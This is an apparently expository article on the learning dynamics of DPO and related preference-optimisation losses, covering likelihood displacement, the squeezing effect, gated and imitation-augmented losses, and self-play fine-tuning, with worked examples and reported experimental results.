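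The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. The factor in front of the brackets is always positive. The chosen response therefore becomes less likely exactly when

⟨g_w, g_l⟩ > ‖g_w‖²

The chosen response becomes less likely when lowering the rejected response's log-probability reduces the chosen one's by more than the direct push raises it. This can happen only if the rejected response has the longer gradient, because an inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The rejected response's log-probability then falls even more than the chosen one's, so the margin keeps growing.

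### Why it takes shared parameters

If every response has its own free logit, the condition can never hold. The inner product of B's gradient, e_B − π, with the DPO direction, e_B − e_A, is then

1 − π(B) + π(A)

which is never negative. It is 1.10 at the start of the example, so B rises. Training on this pair alone can't make B less likely in such a model, however long it continues.

The opposite extreme is a model with only one adjustable number, t, which starts at 0. Raising t by 1 adds 0 to A's logit, 1 to B's, 2 to C's and 4 to D's. We could think of t as informality, with A the most formal answer and D the least. Training can only make B more likely relative to A by raising t, which raises the logits of C and D even more.

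The average effect of t on the logits, weighted by the starting probabilities, is 1.1. The imitation gradient for a response is its own effect minus this average, which is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 for B and 0 − 1.1 = −1.1 for A. Imitating B would therefore lower t slightly. DPO subtracts A's gradient from B's, gets +1.0 and raises t. When t reaches 1, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.67, almost exactly those in the last column of the table.

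Language models lie between these extremes. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding W. A token's logit is the inner product of its unembedding with h. Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which training can adjust every hidden embedding and unembedding directly. They prove that the chosen token cannot become less likely if each response is a single token, the data is a single pair and h stays fixed. Its rate of change has the same factor 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l) as with free logits. Displacement becomes possible once training also changes h, which affects all the tokens together. In the example, t corresponds to h.

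They also work out where the probability goes. Apart from a term that all the other tokens share, the log-probability of another token z rises in proportion to

⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩

where W_w and W_l are the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. If those two tokens have similar meanings, subtraction removes much of what they have in common. The direction that remains may have little to do with the meaning of the chosen token, and a token with the opposite meaning can align with it.

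### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could find. Each prompt asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the answer was a single token, such as Yes or No. After one round of SFT on 1,000 of these prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with β = 0.1. They repeated this with up to ten prompts for each preference and excluded runs in which the loss ever rose.

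| Model | Preference | Largest fall in the chosen token | Harmless gains | Harmful gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of yes | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another spelling of no | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of yes | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of no | yes, Yeah |
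| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of yes | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The largest drop in the chosen token's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because Llama-3-8B had shifted from "Yes" to the same word in lower case or with a leading space. In all the harmful cases, the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, as the theory predicts. In every pair, the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings, W_w − W_l, had a larger component orthogonal to the chosen token's unembedding than along it.

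Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one example, and in models that had skipped SFT. Replacing DPO with IPO did not prevent it either, even though IPO sets a finite target for the margin. OLMo-1B's probability for "No" still fell from 0.88 to 0.01.

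The falls are measured from a high point during training to a later low point, so they can be larger than the net change over training. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of Yes rose by 0.53 on average in the first five steps, so its average starting value can't have been above 0.47. After all 100 steps, four of the six chosen tokens in the table were still more likely than before training, so those four don't meet the paper's definition of displacement, which compares probabilities before and after training. In OLMo-1B, the rise of Yes was brief. Yes had gained 0.40 after five steps of training on No over Never, but by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. These experiments show that training a model to prefer one negative answer over another can push it towards a positive one, but they are weaker evidence that it stays there.

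Adding more prompts can make displacement worse. This can happen when the chosen token for one prompt is the rejected token for another, but Razin and colleagues prove that pairs can also interfere without contradicting each other. Suppose a second prompt comes with a preference for Maybe over Perhaps, and Maybe is already more likely than Perhaps after the first prompt. Training on the second pair then tends to make Maybe more likely for both prompts, and the first prompt's chosen token less likely.

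### Measuring which pairs cause it

For longer responses, computing ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ for every pair in a dataset would be expensive. Razin and colleagues derive a cheaper substitute, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES(y_w, y_l) = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

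This has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The exact expression weights each inner product of hidden embeddings by a coefficient that depends on the model's prediction errors at those positions. CHES sets all the coefficients to one and drops the terms that involve unembeddings. This is fairly crude, since on average only a little over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets tested, but computing CHES takes only one pass of the model over the data.

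To test the CHES score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's CHES scores, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell. In the group with the lowest scores, the likelihood rose. Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings.

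CHES partly measures length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score by adding more of them. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is therefore often longer than the chosen one. This fits the requirement that the rejected response have the larger gradient, since a response's gradient is a sum over its tokens. However, the comparison did not test the difference in length separately, so it is unclear how much of the score's success comes from length alone. To filter data, Razin and colleagues divide the score's first term by the product of the two responses' lengths and its second term by the square of the chosen response's length.

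### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Displacement is probably harmless in many uses. A request for advice has many good answers, and DPO has improved plenty of chatbots even though their chosen responses became less likely. But a maths problem has few correct solutions, so probability lost by a correct one usually goes to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO sometimes lowers scores on maths and reasoning tests. Their main experiment shows that displacement can also do harm when there are many good answers.

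The researchers wanted to make two chatbots, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each chatbot wrote two responses to each of several hundred prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred over any other response. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model selected the preferred one. The researchers then used DPO to train each chatbot on its own pairs.

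After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and results on test prompts were similar. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the fall. The cause was probably that the chatbots already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Training then lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a similar one, much as with No and Never, and both became less likely while compliant answers became more likely. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers both had higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each, and training on only refusal pairs or only compliant pairs also reduced refusals.

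Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Training on so few pairs is brief, which could explain why refusal rates did not fall but not why they rose, so the rise must come from the pairs themselves. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented the fall, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

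A third option was to train on new pairs, each with one refusal and one compliant answer, taken from a variety of other models and labelled by people. This raised the likelihood of the chosen responses. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each dataset, and the rate for this run was five times smaller, so the better data may not explain the whole increase. The filtered and unfiltered runs shared a learning rate, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the data.

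### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) proposes a different explanation, which concerns rejected responses that are already unlikely. It first considers training whose only objective is to lower the probability of one response. If that response is D in the four-response example, reversing the imitation gradient for D changes the logits by +0.40 for A, +0.30 for B, +0.20 for C and −0.90 for D.

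| Response | Before | After lowering D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.464 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.315 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.032 |

Most of the probability that D loses goes to A, the most likely response, and C becomes less likely even though the step did not target it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few options, as it usually is in a pretrained model, and when the option whose probability is being lowered is already unlikely.

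One study looked for this effect in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. The responses came from existing datasets rather than from the models being trained. During DPO, the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell, as did that of the rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and every other kind of response tracked. The log-likelihood fell more slowly for paraphrases of the chosen responses than for paraphrases of the rejected ones, so the models were still learning the preference.

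One experiment tracked where the missing probability went by adding up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight rounds of DPO training. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses by less, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens do not form a response that the model would write, because each is predicted from the preceding words of the chosen response. But the rise shows that the next-token distributions became far more concentrated, which may be why some models repeat phrases after long DPO training.

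Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the whole explanation. DPO pushes the chosen response up as well as pushing the rejected one down. In the simple models where Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect, the upward push exactly cancels the part of the downward push that would make the chosen response less likely. If C is preferred to D, for example, the combined step raises C's logit, lowers D's, and leaves A's and B's unchanged.

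However, the cancellation is exact only when both pushes act on the same next-token distribution. Once two long responses diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the distributions along the rejected response receive only the downward push and squeezing applies to them directly. This effect can make the chosen response less likely only through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland say that the balance of the two pushes is more complicated in real models and leave a fuller analysis for later.

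The two accounts also differ on which data causes the problem. Squeezing should be worst when the model didn't write the rejected responses and assigns them low probability. In the refusal experiment, each chatbot had written both responses, and displacement was still severe. So training on a model's own responses may reduce squeezing, but pairs that are too similar can still cause displacement.

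Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected responses are less unlikely when DPO begins. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than an ordinary SFT model, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four rounds of DPO on both models, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

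Later work applies the analysis to other settings. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that handle both images and text, and traces it to rejected responses that are too easy to tell from the chosen ones. The loss on such pairs is small, but the push on the rejected response can still be disproportionately large. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the approach to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning, and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update.

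### Reducing the push on unlikely responses

If the harm comes from pushing down responses that are already unlikely, training could ease off when a rejected response reaches that point. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate g between 0 and 1:

L_Gate-DPO = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − g · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

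g = σ( α (s − τ) )

Here s measures how likely the tokens of the rejected response currently are, τ is the value of s at which the gate g is half closed, and α sets how sharply it closes. One version of s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with τ = 0.10 and α = 50. The gate is then 0.99 when the mean is 0.20, and 0.02 when the mean is 0.02. The other version is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities. With its default settings, the gate never falls below 0.44. Training treats g as a constant when computing the gradient, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the gate.

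The gate also affects the chosen response indirectly. Once the rejected response has fallen below its reference probability, a smaller g reduces the margin m inside the loss. This keeps the weight σ(−m) higher, so the gradient that raises the chosen response's probability stays large enough to be useful for longer.

Mouiche and Bahi measured changes in log-likelihood after training the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's HH data. The first column of figures shows how much the chosen response gained over the rejected one, without the factor β.

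| Method | Chosen minus rejected | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, mean probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

A fall of 11.90 in log-probability makes a typical chosen response about 150,000 times less likely, although over 100 tokens this is only about 11% per token. DPO separated chosen and rejected responses the most, but also did the most damage to everything else. Gating reduced the separation by around 40% and made the chosen responses slightly more likely. Cal-DPO, which pulls each implicit reward towards a fixed target, kept the chosen responses nearly as likely without a gate, so gating is not the only way to stop the fall.

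The same experiments cast doubt on Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which is to run SFT on both responses before DPO. With the remedy, the log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 12.20, about as much as without it, though that of unrelated responses fell somewhat less. The remedy may improve a model's answers for reasons other than the likelihood of the chosen responses, or its effect may depend on the model and the settings.

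It is less clear that gating improves the answers themselves. Judge models preferred the gated versions in all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%. But the comparisons all used the same 30 prompts, so the 32 results are not independent, and each win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

### Larger and newer models

The largest models in these experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so they are small and old by 2026 standards. Results at this size vary widely by model and dataset. On the HH data, DPO lowered the log-likelihood of the chosen responses by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it raised their log-likelihood in LLaMA-7B by 1.13. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that scale alone doesn't determine squeezing.

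The gradient condition for displacement does not depend on model size, so displacement can in principle occur in larger models too. Greater capacity might help a model separate two similar responses, but a chatbot that already refuses nearly every unsafe request will generate more pairs of two refusals, and such pairs caused displacement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger in the largest models. Checking a training run for displacement takes almost no extra computation, because DPO already computes the log-likelihood of every chosen response to calculate the margin.

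## Adding an imitation term to a preference loss

In the four-response example, a policy that raised B's probability from 0.30 to 0.48 had the same DPO loss as one that lowered it to 0.10. A loss can distinguish these policies only if some part of it depends on B's probability alone.

### Imitating the chosen response

The most direct method adds the imitation loss for the chosen response, with a weight λ:

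L = L_DPO − λ log π(y_w | x)

Any positive λ gives the two policies different losses. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.392 for the policy that raises B and 0.549 for the one that lowers it.

The new term doesn't hold B at a particular probability. It adds a steady upward push. Let w stand for β σ(−m), the weight that DPO gives to a pair, and let g_w and g_l again be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. A small training step now makes the chosen response less likely only if

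⟨g_w, g_l⟩ > (1 + λ / w) ‖g_w‖²

Setting λ to zero gives the condition for DPO alone. Because w shrinks as the margin grows, the imitation term gains influence during training. A chosen response that became less likely early on can therefore become more likely again.

The imitation term also affects responses that nobody has judged. As we saw, DPO allows a policy that gives C 98% of the time if the data compares only A and B. The imitation term rules that policy out. But the chosen response in this data is always A or B, so the combined loss is lowest when C and D have no probability, however small λ is. The model will therefore learn not to give C, even if C is an excellent answer.

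### Penalising only a fall

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference policy. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, give its loss, which in terms of the margin m is

L = −log σ( m − β λ · max( 0, log [ π_ref(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x) ] ) )

The policy that raises B's probability gets no penalty, so its loss stays at the DPO value of 0.318. The other policy makes B a third as likely as before. With β and λ both at 1, its penalty is log 3, or 1.10, and its loss rises to 0.754.

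The chosen response's log-probability can still fall below the reference level, because the penalty is inside the logistic function together with the margin. Below that level, lowering it by 1 still reduces the loss if the rejected response's log-probability falls by more than 1 + λ.

An anchor compares the implicit reward of the chosen response with a fixed threshold δ:

L_anchor = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − δ )

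When δ is zero, the upward push has a weight of β/2 at the reference probability. The weight approaches β as the response becomes less likely and zero as it becomes more likely. The anchor therefore pushes harder when the response is below its reference probability than when it is above it, whereas the plain imitation term has the same weight throughout.

*Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Cosgrove, Grace and Wang, 2026) used this anchor to train Qwen2-Audio, a model that answers questions about recordings. The loss also included DPO and a term that favours the correct answer more strongly when the model receives the real recording than when it receives a distorted or silent one. Accuracy on a validation set rose from 56.0% to 71.4% with the full loss, but only to 64.0% without the anchor and to 70.4% without the DPO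 term.

The anchor therefore mattered more than the preference loss, but it may not have helped by preventing displacement. The questions were multiple choice, so raising the probability of the correct letter is much like ordinary supervised training, and the study has no SFT-only baseline. Changing β alone also moved accuracy between 64.4% and 71.4%, a range nearly as large as the anchor's apparent effect.

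### Losses without a reference policy

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, combines imitation and preference learning in one stage. Its loss is

L_ORPO = −log p(y_w | x) − λ log σ( log [ odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x) ] ), where odds(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(y | x))

Here p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so a response doesn't get a lower value just for being long. The imitation term has full weight and λ scales the comparison term, the reverse of adding a small imitation term to DPO. ORPO can therefore start from a pretrained model, without a separate SFT stage or a reference policy.

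The odds ratio is not purely relative, because for the same ratio of probabilities, it is larger when both probabilities are higher. If each response in the example is a single token, B is twice as likely as A under both policies, but the odds ratio is 2.92 under the policy that raises B's probability and 2.11 under the one that lowers it.

SimPO, by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), also drops the reference policy, but it has no imitation term:

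L_SimPO = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

Dividing by the number of tokens |y| gives the average log-probability. The pair's weight drops below one half only when the chosen response leads by more than the target margin γ. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows past γ, whereas IPO's loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a margin without a reference policy "absolute" because it depends on which response currently has the higher probability under the model. But the margin is still a difference between two responses' scores. SimPO, which uses such a margin, can't distinguish a policy that raises both probabilities from one that lowers both if the ratio between them is the same, as the table shows for β = 1 and single-token responses.

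| Loss | B rises to 0.48 | B falls to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| SimPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| DPO plus likelihood, λ = 0.1 | 0.392 | 0.549 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 1 | 0.318 | 0.754 |
| DPO plus anchor, δ = 0 | 0.804 | 1.705 |
| ORPO, λ = 1 | 1.028 | 2.690 |

### Ratings of single responses

Another option is to do without pairs. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a label for each response, desirable or undesirable. Leaving out the weights that balance the two groups, its losses are

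desirable: 1 − σ( β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − β z )

undesirable: 1 − σ( β z − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] )

where z is an estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The role of z follows from the derivation of DPO. A policy that is optimal for a reward r satisfies r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z. Averaging over the policy's responses gives an average reward of β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β log Z. Subtracting this average from the reward of one response cancels Z and leaves the quantity inside KTO's logistic function. In effect, KTO compares a response's reward with the average reward of the policy's responses, so even a loss for single responses needs a point of comparison. In practice, z is a rough estimate shared by all examples in a batch.

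With B desirable, A undesirable and β = 1, the average KTO loss is 0.380 for the policy that raises B and 0.467 for the one that lowers it. KTO distinguishes the two policies less sharply than most of the methods above because the second policy's steep fall in A partly offsets its fall in B.

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *UFT*, treat demonstrations as rated responses too. They omit the term with Z and use β log(π / π_ref) directly as the reward. Training reduces the gap between this implicit reward and a rating between 0 and 1, and every demonstration counts as a response with the top rating. With a squared error, the loss for a demonstration is

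L = ( σ( β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] ) − 1 )²

They argue that this can replace SFT because both losses fall as the demonstration becomes more likely. The two losses can still have different optima when demonstrators disagree. If 70% write B and 30% write C, SFT matches those shares, whereas the squared loss at β = 1 is lowest when B has a probability of about 0.65 and C about 0.35.

Omitting Z also changes what a rating means. A rating of 1 now trains the policy to make the response more likely than it is under the reference policy. If all four responses deserve the top rating, no policy can do that for all of them, because their probabilities must add up to one. With Z in the formula, four equal rewards would leave the policy unchanged.

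In the main experiment, a model trained with UFT learned from 20,000 demonstrations and 20,000 rated responses together. The closest comparison is a model that learned from the demonstrations with SFT and then from the ratings with UNA, the loss that UFT builds on. Mistral-7B averaged 32.8 on six benchmarks with UFT and 29.2 with SFT followed by UNA. Most of the gap came from IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the scores were 46.0 and 26.8.

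However, the two-stage baseline seems to have gone wrong. The average AlpacaEval answer had a length of 908 after SFT, but between 4,945 and 6,215 after the second stage, depending on the preference method. That is close to the untrained model's 6,554, so the second stage may have undone what the model learned in SFT about when to stop. For the larger Qwen 32B, the averages on the same benchmarks were 52.4 and 51.1, and the AlpacaEval win rates were almost identical. Combining the stages therefore seems to help mainly when the second stage would otherwise undo the first.

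Adding more demonstrations did not reliably help. With the number of rated responses fixed, increasing the demonstrations from 16,000 to 260,000 lowered Mistral's TruthfulQA score from 56.7 to 50.2 and hardly changed its IFEval score. TruthfulQA tests resistance to common falsehoods.

### Imitation as a guard against over-optimisation

In theory, adding an imitation term can help even when displacement is not a concern, because it limits over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in what it has learned about people's preferences, especially for responses the data doesn't cover. Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), which Zhihan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds an SFT loss to DPO for this purpose, as Jiang and colleagues note in their survey.

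The argument treats training as a game against an adversary. Given a policy, the adversary picks a reward function r that fits the comparisons fairly well but makes the policy look as bad as possible next to a baseline policy μ. The aim is to find the policy that does best in this worst case:

max_π min_r { E_{y∼π} r(x, y) − E_{y∼μ} r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + η L_BT(r) }

L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss for training a reward model, and η sets how closely the adversary's reward must fit the data. Under suitable conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the familiar π_r = π_ref exp(r / β) / Z, and the terms that involve π add up to β log Z. Replacing r by β log(π_r / π_ref) + β log Z cancels log Z. Apart from a constant, what remains to minimise is

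η L_DPO(π) − β E_{y∼μ} [ log π(y | x) ]

Dividing by η gives DPO plus an imitation loss with weight λ = β / η. The imitation term therefore comes from assuming the worst about responses on which the comparisons give little information. Its weight is smaller when the reward has to fit the comparisons more closely.

The baseline μ determines which responses the model imitates. Jiang and colleagues describe RPO's SFT loss as using samples from the base model, whereas the common version imitates the chosen responses. This choice strongly affects C and D. The table shows the policies that minimize the combined loss for β = 1, a very small λ, and judges who prefer B to A 75% of the time.

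| Response | Reference policy | Imitating chosen responses | Imitating reference samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Imitating samples from the reference policy is equivalent to adding a forward KL penalty, which keeps responses without preference labels at their original probabilities. This partly replaces the penalty that DPO lacks, without requiring new samples during training.

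### How much imitation helps

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with five values of λ between 0.01 and 0.5. The best value, 0.03, gave a length-corrected win rate of 26.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 24.3% for DPO alone. The raw win rate was 21.9% for both. The 1.8-point gain in the length-corrected rate is very small, since a win rate near 25% on the test's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers also chose the best λ using the same test.

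The sweep also covered a narrower range than it seems to. Yuan and colleagues stopped at a weight of 0.5 because the weighted imitation term was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. But training depends on gradients, which can differ greatly between losses of equal size. DPO's loss starts at 0.69, so the unweighted imitation loss must have been about 1.4, which is plausible only as an average per token.

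In that case, for a response of 300 tokens, a λ of 0.03 adds 0.0001 to the coefficient of each chosen token. DPO's coefficient starts at 0.005 if β is 0.01, as in the paper's matched runs. Even a λ of 0.5 would add only a third as much as DPO. These figures may understate the effect of imitation, since much of DPO's push on the chosen response can cancel against its push on the rejected one. Still, the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of heavy imitation.

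In the same comparison, Yuan and colleagues' Hybrid-DPO improved on DPO more than the imitation term did, with a length-corrected win rate of 28.8%. It ignores the reference policy's preference whenever that preference favours the rejected response. With Hybrid-DPO, the model gave the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one in 60.4% of validation pairs, up from 55.9%. The imitation term raised this share only to 56.3%. But the share is a relative measure, and the imitation term is meant to protect the likelihood of the chosen response itself.

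Pang and colleagues found that adding an imitation term for every preference pair made DPO much worse. Both studies started from a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and trained on UltraFeedback, but they used different judge models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Yuan and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 9.4% |
| DPO plus likelihood | 26.1% | 4.3% |
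| DPO-Positive | – | 4.5% |
| ORPO | – | 5.4% |
| KTO | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| SimPO | 30.7% | 6.8% |
| MixDPO | – | 14.4% |

SimPO beats DPO in one column and loses to it in the other, so the choice of judge probably affects the ranking. ORPO's result doesn't test its main attraction, because the model had already been through SFT. The two results for DPO plus likelihood are still hard to reconcile. They may differ because of the weight on the likelihood term, which Yuan and colleagues tuned, while Pang and colleagues report a single result.

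### Imitating only the close calls

Pang and colleagues' own method, MixDPO, uses imitation for some pairs and DPO for the others. Each UltraFeedback response comes with a rating from a language model. If the chosen response's rating is at least 0.5 higher than the rejected one's, MixDPO trains on the pair with DPO. If the gap is smaller, the ratings barely distinguish the two responses, so MixDPO discards the comparison and trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Training starts with the pairs that have the largest rating gaps and ends with an SFT stage on the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps.

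This avoids using DPO on pairs that are likely to cause displacement, without discarding them. With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 16.8% to 36.7% (the table gives the length-corrected gain). With Mistral-7B, the length-corrected rate rose from 5.1% to 7.7%. On Arena-Hard, however, Llama-3-8B scored lower with MixDPO (16.6%) than with DPO (20.4%), although Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across benchmarks.

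Much of the gain in raw win rate may come from selecting and ordering the pairs. SelectiveDPO, an earlier method that also trains on easy pairs before difficult ones but discards the most difficult, reached 30.4% without imitation. Its length-corrected win rate was only 8.9%, so the SFT stage seems to matter more for that measure.

The benefit depends heavily on which pairs the model imitates. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 sent 18,653 pairs to SFT and lowered the length-corrected win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. At a threshold of 1.5, the win rate was 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. In another test, Pang and colleagues swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest, and the win rate fell to 8.7%, slightly below DPO. The method needs replication because this small change removed its whole advantage over DPO.

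Imitating all the chosen responses did even worse. SFT on every chosen response in UltraFeedback lowered Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate from 3.7% to 0.3% and its raw win rate from 10.2% to 1.7%. For Mistral-7B, the same training gave rates of 2.9% and 2.6%, slightly above the starting model's but below DPO's. Adding the rejected responses as demonstrations lowered both rates for both models.

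Imitation may have protected other abilities. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 38.5% before preference training, 30.5% after DPO, 28.5% after SelectiveDPO and 38.5% after MixDPO. This fits Razin and colleagues' suggestion that displacement does more harm in maths. But all the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test of only 200 problems. The gap between DPO and MixDPO was also smaller for Llama-3-8B, at 1.5 points.

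### When the chosen response is mediocre

The chosen response may be a poor one to imitate, because it only has to be better than the response it was compared with. Suppose B is the best of four responses, but the data contains only a preference for C over D. One DPO step of size 1 at β = 1 lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.275, while an imitation step of the same size on C lowers it to 0.217. The preference for C over D is correct, but the imitation loss also rewards moving probability from B to C.

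Results from Pang and colleagues partly support this objection. The researchers suggest that full SFT failed because UltraFeedback was built for preference learning, so its chosen responses are poor demonstrations. They also trained models with DPO on either 2,000 pairs of good responses or 2,000 pairs of bad ones. The good pairs led to a slightly worse result for Llama-3-8B and a slightly better one for Mistral-7B, roughly as expected from a loss that ignores absolute quality. But the two responses in each pair had equal ratings, so neither set contained much preference to learn.

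The objection is weaker when the chosen response is known to be good. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang et al., 2024) tested its imitation term on reasoning problems, where the chosen response reaches the correct answer. The objection is also weaker when the model wrote the responses itself, because the winner of a comparison is then usually better than the model's average answer.

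Even then, imitation doesn't always help. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that handles images and text, and found that adding an SFT term to DPO worsened results in most task areas. They suspect overfitting on simple examples, which is a different problem from mediocre responses. The exception was counting, where the model tended to state a total before counting the objects, and imitating better answers helped correct this.

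Open training recipes therefore weight the imitation term differently. Meta gave it a weight of 0.2 during DPO for Llama 3 (2024), while Yu and colleagues set it to zero. When they trained on pairs written by other models, the model learned to rank the responses most accurately if it was first trained to imitate the chosen ones and then trained with DPO, using the imitation-trained model as the new reference.

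## Turning demonstrations into comparisons

Preference pairs can also come from demonstrations alone. The demonstration is the chosen response and the model writes the rejected one, so nobody has to judge which is better. This assumes that the demonstration is better than the model's response.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call their version SPIN. It starts from a model that has already been through SFT and repeats the following round:

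1. The current model π_t writes a response y′ to every prompt in the demonstration data.
2. Each demonstration y is paired with y′, as chosen and rejected response.
3. The DPO loss trains the model on these pairs, with π_t as the reference policy.
4. The trained model becomes π_(t+1) and writes the rejected responses for the next round.

If q is the distribution of the demonstrators' responses, the loss for one round is

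L_SPIN = − E_(y∼q, y′∼π_t) [ log σ( β log [ π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ] − β log [ π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x) ] ) ]

The same response can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and demonstrators write B 70% of the time while the model writes it 50% of the time. B is then chosen over A in 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% of pairs, and A over B in 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%. The other half contain the same response twice and have no effect. Among the pairs that differ, the odds are seven to three in favour of B, even though no one has judged B to be better.

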